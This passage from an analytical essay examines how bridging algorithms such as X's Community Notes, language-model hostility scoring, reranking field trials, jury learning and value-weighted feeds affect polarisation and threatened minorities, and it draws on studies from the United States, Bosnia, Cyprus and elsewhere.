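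If only group A had rated Note 1, the ratings could not show whether the note was helpful or just agreeable to group A. The software resolves this by penalizing large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes as much as it can to viewpoint. In this example, it would assign about 0.12 to the note term and 0.58 to the viewpoint, and the note would fail.

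X's live system also rejects notes whose viewpoint is too far from the centre, and it runs additional models for certain topics and groups of users. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, each of these models still places people on a single line.

### Bridging in feeds, civic software and mediation

Community Notes decides only which corrections appear under posts. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue for using the same principle much more widely. They define a bridging system as one that helps opposing groups understand and trust each other better, so that they can argue constructively or work together. Their examples come from recommender systems, software for large civic discussions, and meetings led by a facilitator or mediator.

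They think feeds, civic discussion programs and mediation are more alike than they appear, because each allocates people's attention. A feed ranks posts. Polis, a civic discussion program, asks people to vote on short statements written by other participants, groups the participants by how they voted, and highlights statements with support in every group. A mediator decides who speaks next and which remark to return to. In all three cases, someone can choose to direct attention to what the opposing sides both value.

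On the invented platform, engineers could add to each post's score the lower of its approval rates in groups A and B. A post approved of by 60% of group A and 5% of group B would gain 5 points, while one approved of by 30% and 25% would gain 25. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement, but they leave open how far the two goals conflict, which only trials on real feeds can answer.

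Their aim is close to what Lubin and Gilbert call productive disagreement, and Community Notes provides some evidence on whether bridging encourages it. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the 2022 change. Afterwards, the share of negative interactions in contributors' ratings of one another's notes rose from 0.32 to 0.39. But they disagreed less often along party lines, and a measure of their division into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

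This is encouraging, but the study was observational. The pool of contributors was also growing, though the pattern held among people who took part in both periods. The study looked at contributors to a fact-checking programme, who may not behave like people reading an ordinary feed.

### Accurate notes that few people see

Published notes seem fairly good. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) cites research suggesting that they tend to be accurate on at least some subjects. Americans across the political spectrum trust them, according to *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. It is less certain that bridging itself improved the notes. When Bertani and colleagues asked ten evaluators to judge 160 notes, those from after the change scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to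 chance.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), the Twitter employees who introduced the algorithm, found that people who saw a note it had selected were less likely to reshare the post the note was attached to. Later research also found that posts with notes get fewer reposts and that the people who wrote the posts are more likely to delete them.

However, most proposed notes never appear. A study cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that 8.3% of notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025 reached "helpful" status, while 87.7% never received a verdict. Another study found that 74% of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note never showed it. This is partly intentional, since a strict test also keeps out bad notes. But the notes that pass appear an average of about 26 hours after the post, and a typical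 post gets half its reposts within about six hours.

The delay matters most when a rumour about a minority leads to violence. In the summer of 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in the English town of Southport, false posts described him as a Muslim asylum seeker, and rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos concluded Community Notes had "failed to mitigate the harmful, inaccurate information that fuelled the crisis". Hardly any notes were visible to users during the riots.

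### Adoption by Meta, and notes written by AI

Meta used X's published code to build the programme that replaced its American fact-checkers in 2025, and YouTube and TikTok have started similar programmes. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It said that 1.4 million American contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people had seen a note in July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that this is only about one note for every 28 contributors.

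The programme also reaches few of the posts that professional fact-checkers would have corrected. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. A note on Meta's platforms also doesn't reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" rating from a fact-checker could. The feed may therefore keep promoting a post after contributors have corrected it.

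X has tried to get more notes by letting AI programs write them. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report that eight bots now write half of the notes on X. The researcher Renée DiResta built such a program to correct rumours about the 2026 American midterm elections. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

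The people who run the programme answer that AI only proposes notes and human raters still decide which ones appear, which is the central argument of *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). This is a reasonable defence of the final decision, but someone also has to decide which posts deserve a note. The number of notes an AI writer may propose depends partly on how many of its earlier notes succeeded. This rewards concentrating on fake giveaways and avoiding subjects on which groups rarely agree.

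### One line for many divisions

The model places people on a single line, which suits a country where most disputes are between left and right. But people in India may divide by religion, caste, language, region and party, and someone's position on one of these divisions need not predict their position on another.

Defenders reply that nobody programmed left and right into the algorithm. Muffett's *Twitter Community Notes* quotes an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who pointed out that the algorithm had inferred the American divide from the ratings. He suggested that it could also find and bridge the divides in other cultures.

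This is an advantage over a power-sharing council, which has to list the groups in advance. But the software finds whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that leads to violence. An expert consulted by the Oversight Board gave the example of a country where politics divides liberals from conservatives but contributors rate notes according to which football star they support. The software would then publish notes that rival fans agreed on.

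Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough to describe raters' positions. They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, first with one line and then with two. The second line clearly improved predictions of ratings they had held back, and a third added little. They interpreted the first line as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the second line didn't just reflect a note's subject, they estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine. These positions still helped predict ratings of the omitted notes.

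The second division is closely related to which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. This doesn't prove that X wrongly rejected the unpublished notes, since some may have been poor notes that the present rule would reject even with a second line in the model. X would have to decide whether a note must win agreement across both divisions, which would leave even fewer notes, or across either one, which would let more partisan notes through.

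According to its documentation, X uses one line "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones) and expects to add more as the data grow. Using one line was sensible for a small programme, but it is harder to justify with more than 200 million ratings.

### Evidence from divided and multilingual publics

Bridging works worst on some of the subjects that divide ethnic and religious groups most. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted English-language notes by keyword and calculated how many X had published:

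| Subject | Share of notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All notes, including those on no listed subject | 10.9% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Raters of notes on Israel and Gaza also differed about as widely along the second line as along the first, so a left-right divide describes that dispute poorly. The figures don't show how many of the rejected notes were true, or how many Israelis and Palestinians rated them.

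Only 2,540 of the 2.3 million notes were in Hindi, which has more than 500 million speakers, though the count misses Hindi in Latin letters and notes that Indians wrote in English. X published 8.4% of the Hindi notes. Of the ten languages that Andreou and Sirivianos studied, only Hindi and Greek had below-average publication rates. The Greek rate was low mostly because the notes had attracted too few ratings. After the researchers adjusted for this, it rose from 7.8% to 11.7%, slightly above the average for all notes. The Hindi rate rose only to 9.3%, still below average, and the researchers could not tell why. The data contain nothing about raters' religion or caste, so researchers can't use them to tell whether X publishes notes that Indian Muslims or Dalits support less often than others.

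Recruiting more raters is the obvious remedy for a shortage of ratings. Lowering the threshold for small languages would be riskier, because an organised campaign needs fewer people to take over a small pool of raters.

The Oversight Board considered these problems when Meta asked where it should not introduce notes. The Board advised against introducing them in countries that are in crisis or protracted conflict, or that have persistent obstacles to internet access. It urged "extreme caution" where the divisions that drive violence don't fall along a single line, and warned that misleading notes could win consensus among majority groups and harm a minority. If Meta follows this advice, it will probably keep notes out of Myanmar and Ethiopia. That would be prudent, but it would mean bridging isn't ready for the places where Facebook's failures did the most damage.

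### When the majority rejects a truth

Suppose 10% of a country's people belong to a minority, and the majority divides evenly between left and right. A hundred people, in the same proportions, rate two notes. The first, under a post by a minority politician, falsely accuses his community of storing weapons. The second, under a police denial that officers beat members of the minority, correctly cites evidence that they did. As before, μ is 0.3 and everyone is equally lenient.

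| | Helpful, majority left | Helpful, majority right | Helpful, minority | Note term if the line is left–right | Note term if the line is majority–minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| True report | 30% | 30% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.35 |

If the split between left and right explains most ratings, the software puts the majority's two wings at opposite ends of the line. The minority belongs to neither wing and may end up in the middle, where its ten raters count as only ten people out of a hundred. The false accusation then passes because both ends support it, even though every minority rater rejected it. If the software instead finds the division between majority and minority, the ten raters together count as much as the other ninety, and the accusation fails.

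The true report fails either way. Finding the right division, between majority and minority, gives the minority something like a veto over notes but no power to publish one. Under that division, the report would pass only if at least 40% of the majority called it helpful, which is still far better than the 82% the old rule would have required. But a majority that refuses to believe the beatings happened can keep the evidence off the post.

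Most people in Myanmar supported the army in 2017, and they could have approved notes repeating its version of events. Many Rohingya could not have taken part, because Community Notes contributors need an established account and a safe way to use it.

Two features of the real system could make a minority's position worse. Bertani and colleagues describe a filter that removes raters who consistently diverge from the consensus, and a rule that new contributors can write notes only after earning that right by rating in line with other people's eventual verdicts. These measures keep out trolls and careless raters. But they might also reduce the influence of a group that is right when most people are wrong, because its ratings will diverge from the consensus too.

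The designers have a good answer to part of this objection. Rejecting a note removes nothing from the platform, so the victims of the beatings can still post their evidence and a newspaper can still report it. A system that publishes only what both sides accept will miss many truths, but it will seldom publish one side's propaganda as a correction, and people may trust its corrections for that reason. A minority may be safer with bridging than with a majority vote or a company that fears offending the government.

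This answer doesn't work as well for a feed. If a platform ranked all posts by cross-group approval, the minority's evidence would fall in the ranking, along with group B's posts about police violence on the invented platform. That would be closer to reducing a post's distribution than to withholding a note. A problem that is tolerable for fact-checks would then affect everything the minority wanted others to hear.

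A platform could partly protect against this by combining bridging with proportional representation. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) considers software that picks a few statements to represent a large discussion. Bridging tends to pick statements with broad appeal, so it may miss niche statements that express a minority's views. The paper proposes an algorithm that makes the selection more diverse and guarantees a form of proportional representation. If the software picked ten statements from a discussion on the invented platform, group B might be entitled to about two that its members supported, whether or not group A liked them.

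A feed could reserve some places in the same way. But a single note either appears or doesn't, so it can't be divided proportionally. For contested facts about a minority, a platform also needs corrections that don't depend on the majority's approval, such as those from professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers can be biased too, and in a 2019 survey cited by Bertani and colleagues, about half of Americans thought they were. A platform that showed both kinds of correction, clearly labelled, could at least publish the truth about one group without needing another group's agreement.

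### The value fixed in advance

Bridging doesn't require people to agree about religion, free expression or harm, but it does rest on two choices made before anyone rates a note. Approval across a division is valued more than approval within one side, and no note appears when the sides disagree. Few people would object to either choice in a dispute about a celebrity's quote. But a persecuted group has good reason to object to both, because it may need other people to learn something they would prefer not to believe.

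Raters decide whether each note is shown, but the companies set the rules. *Community Notes*, Meta's description of its programme, says that "the community" decides what gets rated or written. Meta decides who may contribute, how much agreement a note needs and in which countries the programme runs. X chose the threshold of 0.40 and the single line on which raters are placed, and contributors have no vote on either. A minority that disagrees with an outcome can write another note or recruit more raters, but it has no right to a second line or a separate count of its own ratings.

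Outsiders have some influence because anyone can examine X's code and look for groups that the formula serves badly, which is how Andreou and Sirivianos found the second division. But this scrutiny depends on X continuing to release the ratings. X keeps only its latest release online, and the number of usable ratings in it fell from 212.9 million in mid-June 2026 to 55.7 million in early July, so nobody can now repeat Andreou and Sirivianos's full analysis from the public data.

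## Field experiments that replace the engagement objective

Researchers can test a different ranking without a platform's cooperation by paying volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts and reorders the platform's posts before they appear on the screen. If the researchers leave some volunteers' feeds unchanged and survey everyone, they can find out whether the new order changed how people feel about their opponents. Lubin and Gilbert wanted platforms to distinguish productive from destructive disagreement while their systems are running, and these trials are probably the closest anyone has come to trying that on real feeds.

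### Measuring constructive conflict

Much of the thinking behind the trials comes from Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2022), he borrowed "conflict transformation" from peacebuilding. Mediators who use it try to replace threats and dehumanising language with forms of conflict that leave the parties able to deal with each other later, without expecting them to agree. Stray considered ranking a useful place to intervene, though he didn't think social media was the main cause of polarisation in most countries.

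Stray was wary of the obvious remedy of showing people more content from the other side. In a study reported in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the opposing camp. After a month, the Republicans among them had become more conservative. Stray thought diverse content might work better if it was also civil, but he mainly recommended that platforms keep measuring the results.

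His preferred measure was the "feeling thermometer", which asks people how warmly they feel towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. Affective polarisation is often measured as the gap between a person's warmth towards their own side and towards the other. A platform could use the answers to judge new features, much as Lubin and Gilbert would use health surveys in product tests. It could also train a model to predict the answers and add the predictions to the ranking formula, which would change the objective itself.

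A feeling thermometer measures hostility, but not whether an argument achieved anything. Two neighbours who fight bitterly over a school budget and still like each other will both give warm ratings, which fits the idea of constructive conflict, but so will two neighbours who never discuss anything important.

### From a survey scale to a score for each post

A platform can survey a few thousand people a week, but it has to score millions of posts in a fraction of a second. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to apply survey measures at that scale. Social scientists have already written careful definitions and survey questions for attitudes such as hostility between parties. Jia and colleagues turned these into instructions for a large language model, which estimates how strongly a post expresses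 each attitude. The platform can then move posts with high scores down the feed.

They used eight attitudes from earlier research on American partisans:

- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other party's supporters
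- biased judgement of politically charged facts

In the first experiment, 1,380 American partisans read an imitation feed whose posts the researchers had scored by hand. Moving the worst-scoring posts down the feed reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations. A language model's scores correlated fairly well with the manual ones (0.75), and using them in another experiment with 558 people produced an effect of the same size.

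The method makes a value judgement explicit, since anyone can read the list and object to an item. Few people who support democracy would object to penalising calls for violence. Penalising opposition to cooperation between parties is more debatable, because it would also have penalised an American who refused to compromise over slavery in 1850.

### Reranking hostility on X

Several of the same researchers then used the eight attitudes to score posts in real feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title, describes a trial on X. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model gave each political post one point for every attitude it expressed, and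 the researchers treated posts with four or more points as hostile. These made up about 11% of what participants saw.

The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. The researchers left every feed alone for the first three days. For the next seven, they showed some people fewer hostile posts and others more, and compared each group with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
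|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate two degrees with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers detected no change in time spent, reposts or likes, though a larger trial might have detected one.

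Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that neither chronological feeds nor showing fewer posts by like-minded sources affected polarisation. The results plausibly differ because those changes altered the order or origin of posts, while this experiment targeted what the posts expressed. Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts changed people's feelings no more than increasing them by about a quarter did. The estimates are too imprecise to explain this, but a platform shouldn't assume that doubling the reduction would double the benefit.

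### Five rankings in one trial

A week-long trial of one formula can't show whether the effect lasts or whether another formula would do better. In January 2024 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) announced a contest called *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms. Expert judges would pick the winners, and the organisers would measure the winning algorithms' effects on conflict, well-being and knowledge. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) published the results in a paper of the same name.

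They tested three algorithms from the contest and two that they chose themselves. Those two used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that also helped fund the trial. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension altered what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept the extension for at least a week and completed the first survey. The group sizes below, and the control group's 2,729, include about 300 more people who kept the extension but didn't complete that survey. Effects in the table are in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarisation in the fourth column and a worse experience in the fifth.

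| Ranking | What it did | Users | Polarisation (95% interval) | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | Did the same and lowered insults, threats and outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 |
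| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | 1,433 | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 |
| Added news | Inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | 1,444 | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly −0.051 to −0.003. A randomly chosen treated person would be less polarised than a randomly chosen untreated person about 50.8% of the time. The gap between the parties on the thermometer fell by 1.5 degrees from about 40, but the interval for that drop just includes zero.

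Stray and colleagues found no clear effect on support for violence, empathy, political knowledge or well-being. Social trust, one of the two outcomes that Lubin and Gilbert wanted to measure first, rose by about 0.11 standard deviations among participants who weren't white and 0.04 among those who were, though the second figure may be due to chance. Polarisation fell by about the same amount in both groups, but the researchers asked only about feelings towards the two parties, so the trial provides no evidence about how ethnic groups regarded one another.

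Users also reported slightly worse experiences, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The news and stereotype rankings accounted for most of the decline in user experience. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and the stereotype ranking also removed posts that people may have valued.

The effect on engagement was mixed. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, where they had averaged about three minutes a day on their computers. X could apparently have reduced hostility and increased viewing time with the same change.

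Diverse approval, the ranking closest to Community Notes, was the only one to reduce time on X, by half a minute a day, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. This is disappointing for bridging, but it isn't a fair test of the principle, because a language model guessed how valuable an average member of each party would find the posts, and no actual Republicans or Democrats approved them. The researchers hadn't systematically checked the model's guesses. This ranking also started about a month later than the first two.

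The measures of constructive speech were imperfect too. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) had suggested that software could usefully sort comments by such qualities. But Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for "nuance" while preparing their own formula because it mostly detected long comments. They also dropped one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts.

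The effect was small but could still be worthwhile, because a platform could apply the change to everyone and keep it running. However, all five rankings used posts that the platform's engagement-based system had already selected, and nobody yet knows how people would respond to a feed built around a different objective from the start.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

A divided society outside the United States may not respond the same way. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate Facebook for a week in July 2019. The week included the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, in which Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys in 1995. Arguments about the war intensify around that date, so the researchers predicted that participants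 who deactivated Facebook would view other ethnic groups more favorably.

Instead, among the 353 people who finished, those who had left Facebook scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on an index of regard for other groups, with an interval of about −0.45 to −0.03. The index included warmth, willingness to cooperate and comfort with social contact. People who left also felt less anxious and knew less about current events.

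To explain the result, the researchers compared towns. They found the harm almost entirely among people in ethnically homogeneous towns, and no effect in mixed ones. People who left Facebook said they spent more time with friends and family, who in a homogeneous town would mostly belong to their own ethnic group. Facebook may have been the main place where some of them heard from people in other groups.

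This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the data. The sample was also small and mostly Bosniak, and more people dropped out when asked to leave Facebook than when asked to stay. Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* and found no overall effect. In part of the sample, however, the effect varied with the diversity of people's offline contacts, in the same direction as in Bosnia.

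Neither experiment tested a new ranking, so they don't contradict the American results. A Bosnian might benefit from a feed with less hatred and still be worse off with no feed at all. But the experiments show that the effect of a platform depends on what people would otherwise be doing. A rule that cut the time people spent on Facebook, or removed every post about ethnic politics, could make relations worse in a segregated town and have no effect in a mixed one.

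The American measures would also need changes. A score for partisan hostility won't detect contempt for an ethnic group that has no party. According to *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025), people in most countries don't interact mainly with political actors or content on social media, so a ranking that adjusts only political posts might miss most of the relevant content.

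*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes a short video in which Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Edo celebrities asked Nigerians to stop posting hate towards other ethnic groups. The researchers put the video in people's feeds as a promoted post and found that it reduced hate and limited its spread. These outcomes are more relevant to a threatened minority than how warmly people feel towards a party.

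Better evidence may come soon. In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) planned to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, and to measure outcomes including groups' attitudes toward each other. They scheduled data collection throughout 2026. A platform that wants to know how a ranking works in Bosnia will still have to test it there.

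### Whose judgement of harm the software learns

Every formula in these trials relies on software that learned to recognise hostility or compassion from people's judgements. Google's engineers, for example, trained the Jigsaw classifiers on people's ratings of 11,973 comments from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and the New York Times. Even if everybody accepts the goal of reducing harm, they can therefore still disagree about what the software should count as harmful.

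For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), Nayeon Lee, Chani Jung and colleagues had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same English posts as hateful or not. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. The two countries furthest apart differed on 26%, often because people read sarcasm differently or held strong views on a divisive subject.

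Ethnicity matters within a country too. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters judge the same comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was neither. Their ratings differed significantly on comments that referred to identity.

Engineers usually settle such disagreements by averaging the ratings or taking the majority rating, which can hide a minority's view. Suppose the raters on the invented platform match its users, with 80% from group A and 20% from group B. The first post mocks group B's religious fast, and the second mocks group A's national anthem.

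| | Group A raters who call it harmful | Group B raters who call it harmful | All raters | Jury of six from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about the fast | 20% | 90% | 34% | 55% |
| Joke about the anthem | 45% | 10% | 38% | 27.5% |

Averaging across all raters makes the anthem joke look slightly worse and hides that nearly everyone in group B objected to the other joke. The engineers might never notice, because a typical training file records only the final label.

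The last column uses the idea behind *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022). The method works in four steps:

1. The software learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a post, using that person's past ratings and background.
2. The designer specifies a jury, such as six people from group A and six from group B.
3. The software draws raters who fit the description and predicts their verdicts on a new post.
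4. It repeats the draw with other suitable raters and reports the typical verdict.

When moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed. Someone has to write down whose judgements count and in what proportion, so the designer can no longer attribute decisions simply to "the raters". A critic can then ask why group B has six seats instead of two, or why none of its six jurors has left the faith.

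Jury learning doesn't resolve those questions, and the jurors never see the post. A model predicts their opinions, which is risky for a small sect with few raters in the data, because the model may instead predict what other people of the same religion tend to think. A platform could use the method to find posts on which the groups probably disagree, then ask real people from each group about them.

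### What the trials can't detect

When Facebook began paying publishers for clicks in Myanmar, clickbait sites replaced legitimate news. A browser extension can't reproduce that kind of change, because politicians and publishers won't notice a few thousand people seeing a calmer feed and so won't write differently. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because writers would learn that constructive posts reach more people, and users, once less polarised, would share less hostile material. They may be right, but writers could also learn to imitate the signals that the software rewards, for instance by presenting a false rumour about a minority as a compassionate personal story.

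The samples were also unusual. Participants had to use social media on a computer, although most people use their phones. Stray's team approached more than 250,000 people, and only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the treatment and control groups completed surveys at similar rates. About 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

Even a longer trial with a better sample would depend on the outcomes researchers chose. The contest let outsiders propose rankings, but the organisers decided what would count as success. In a lecture on the project, Budak (2026) described how difficult it was to construct the outcomes and how the researchers relied on toxicity scores. Her team announced the outcomes in advance, which stops researchers from picking whichever result looks best afterwards but doesn't give the people whose feeds might change any say in what the result should be.

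### Less hostility during a protest

If a ranking hid group B's videos of police beating group B members, the two groups might dislike each other less, and researchers running a trial could record this as an improvement.

Many Americans applied similar reasoning to the civil rights movement. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57% said sit-ins and Freedom Rides would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South. Two years later, in his letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King replied to such critics, complaining of people who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension". He opposed violence but thought nonviolent tension could force a community to face an injustice. Stray would probably agree, since he aims to make conflict constructive, not to end it.

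Warmer feelings can even work against the weaker group. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Saguy, Tausch and colleagues gave one group of participants the power to divide rewards between itself and another group. When the groups talked beforehand about what they had in common, the weaker group expected fair treatment, but the stronger one still favoured itself. The researchers also found that Arab citizens of Israel with more Jewish friends tended to support social change less, although this is only a correlation.

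In the formula that ranked toxic posts lower, moral outrage could lower a post's score by at most 1/18 of a point, while a personal story could raise it by 1/6. A victim's account of a beating might therefore score quite well. But "fearmongering", which the classifier defines as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue, could lower the score by 1/6. An accurate warning that the army was coming might be marked down that much, unless the software could distinguish justified alarm from false alarm.

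The polarisation index has a similar problem. It subtracts warmth towards the other side from warmth towards one's own, so it improves if people like their own side less. That may be healthy for a Republican or a Democrat who idolises a party, but solidarity can protect a persecuted minority, and a platform shouldn't count its loss as progress.

A platform's engineers could argue that they already influence how groups feel about each other without anyone's permission, and that a feed chosen to reduce hostility is no less legitimate than one chosen to increase clicks. This is a good argument against keeping the engagement objective by default, but it doesn't give researchers or a company the right to choose the replacement alone. Volunteers in a trial agree to have their feeds altered and can remove the browser extension that alters them, but if a platform adopts the ranking method that did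 best in the trial, its users may not be asked for consent or be able to opt out.

Before a trial begins, the groups could choose which outcomes to measure. Group A might want to know whether people feel less hostile, and group B whether users in group A have learned about the beatings. The researchers would report both results for each group, and the platform would adopt a ranking only if it made neither outcome worse. That would stop anyone from reducing hostility by hiding evidence of the beatings. But group A might instead choose a reduction in posts that criticise the police as its outcome, and someone both groups trusted would have to decide whether to accept that as a measure of harm.

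## Feeds whose values each user chooses

If every user could set their own ranking, a platform might not need someone both groups trust to choose a measure of harm. A believer could ask for fewer insults to religion and a comedian for more jokes, and neither would have to win a vote. Companies already describe their products this way. Meta's *User Control*, a guide to the settings on its platforms updated in March 2026, tells users that "we want you to be in charge" of the types of content they see.

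### Ranking by nineteen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes a way to let each user choose a feed's values from a list of basic values used in cultural psychology. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the list, and researchers have tested it in many countries. Its latest version has 19 values, including caring, tolerance, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that share a motive next to each other and conflicting values, such as achievement and caring, on opposite sides.

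The method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and scores it from 0 to 6 on each value.
2. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more).
3. The software multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and adds the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and leaves tied posts in the platform's original order.

In symbols, where wₖ is the user's weight for value k and vₖ is the post's score on it:

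> score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose a post about preparing for a religious festival scores 5 for tradition, 2 for pleasure and 0 for everything else. For a believer who gives tradition a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of −0.5, the post's total is 5 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 4. For someone who has left the faith and weights only tradition, at −1, the total is −5. The post could therefore appear first in the believer's feed and last in the other person's.

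The researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with people's ratings of 4,562 posts. On average, the model's scores differed from the typical human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's scores differed from those of the other raters by 1.07 points. But a typical rating can hide a disagreement between groups, as it did with the jokes about the fast and the anthem.

The scale also gives a post 0 for tolerance whether it attacks tolerance or has nothing to do with it. A member of group B who turns tolerance up will therefore see more tolerant posts, but that slider can't push a hateful post below an unrelated one, such as a photograph of a cake. If the hateful post is about defending the nation, it may even rise in the feed of someone who values "societal security".

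### What people recognised and what they chose

In March 2025 the researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed that reflected their own values. They gave 141 American users of X a questionnaire about their values and collected posts from each person's feed. Each participant then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds, one ordered by X's algorithm and the other by a value that mattered to the participant. Participants identified the feed ordered by their value in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

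Some values were much easier to recognise in a feed than others. People identified "caring" in about 90% of cases, but "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming others, in only 47%. The second figure is imprecise because only 17 people saw a feed ranked by that value. Still, interpersonal conformity is probably the value closest to a limit on insults.

In the second study, in July 2025, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, others up to five, and others all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Some complained that they could change too few sliders, and others that they had too many to choose from.

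Among the 47 people who could use every slider, settings usually matched the values in their questionnaires, though only moderately (the average correlation was 0.39). The resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to X's (the correlation was 0.06). Posts about caring, equality and tolerance gained more than those about wealth, power and reputation, and posts about independence and novelty gained more than those about tradition and security.

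This suggests that engagement ranking doesn't give people what they would choose if asked. However, people can recognise a feed without preferring it. The participants were all in the United States, each used the sliders in a single paid session, and nobody tested whether they would still want their chosen feeds a month later.

### MySky, Bonsai and Facebook's controls

By 2026 people could use similar tools outside the laboratory. Many run on Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter and lets its members replace the standard feed. Users have built more than 100,000 feeds there, according to Knight Lab's *Bluesky*.

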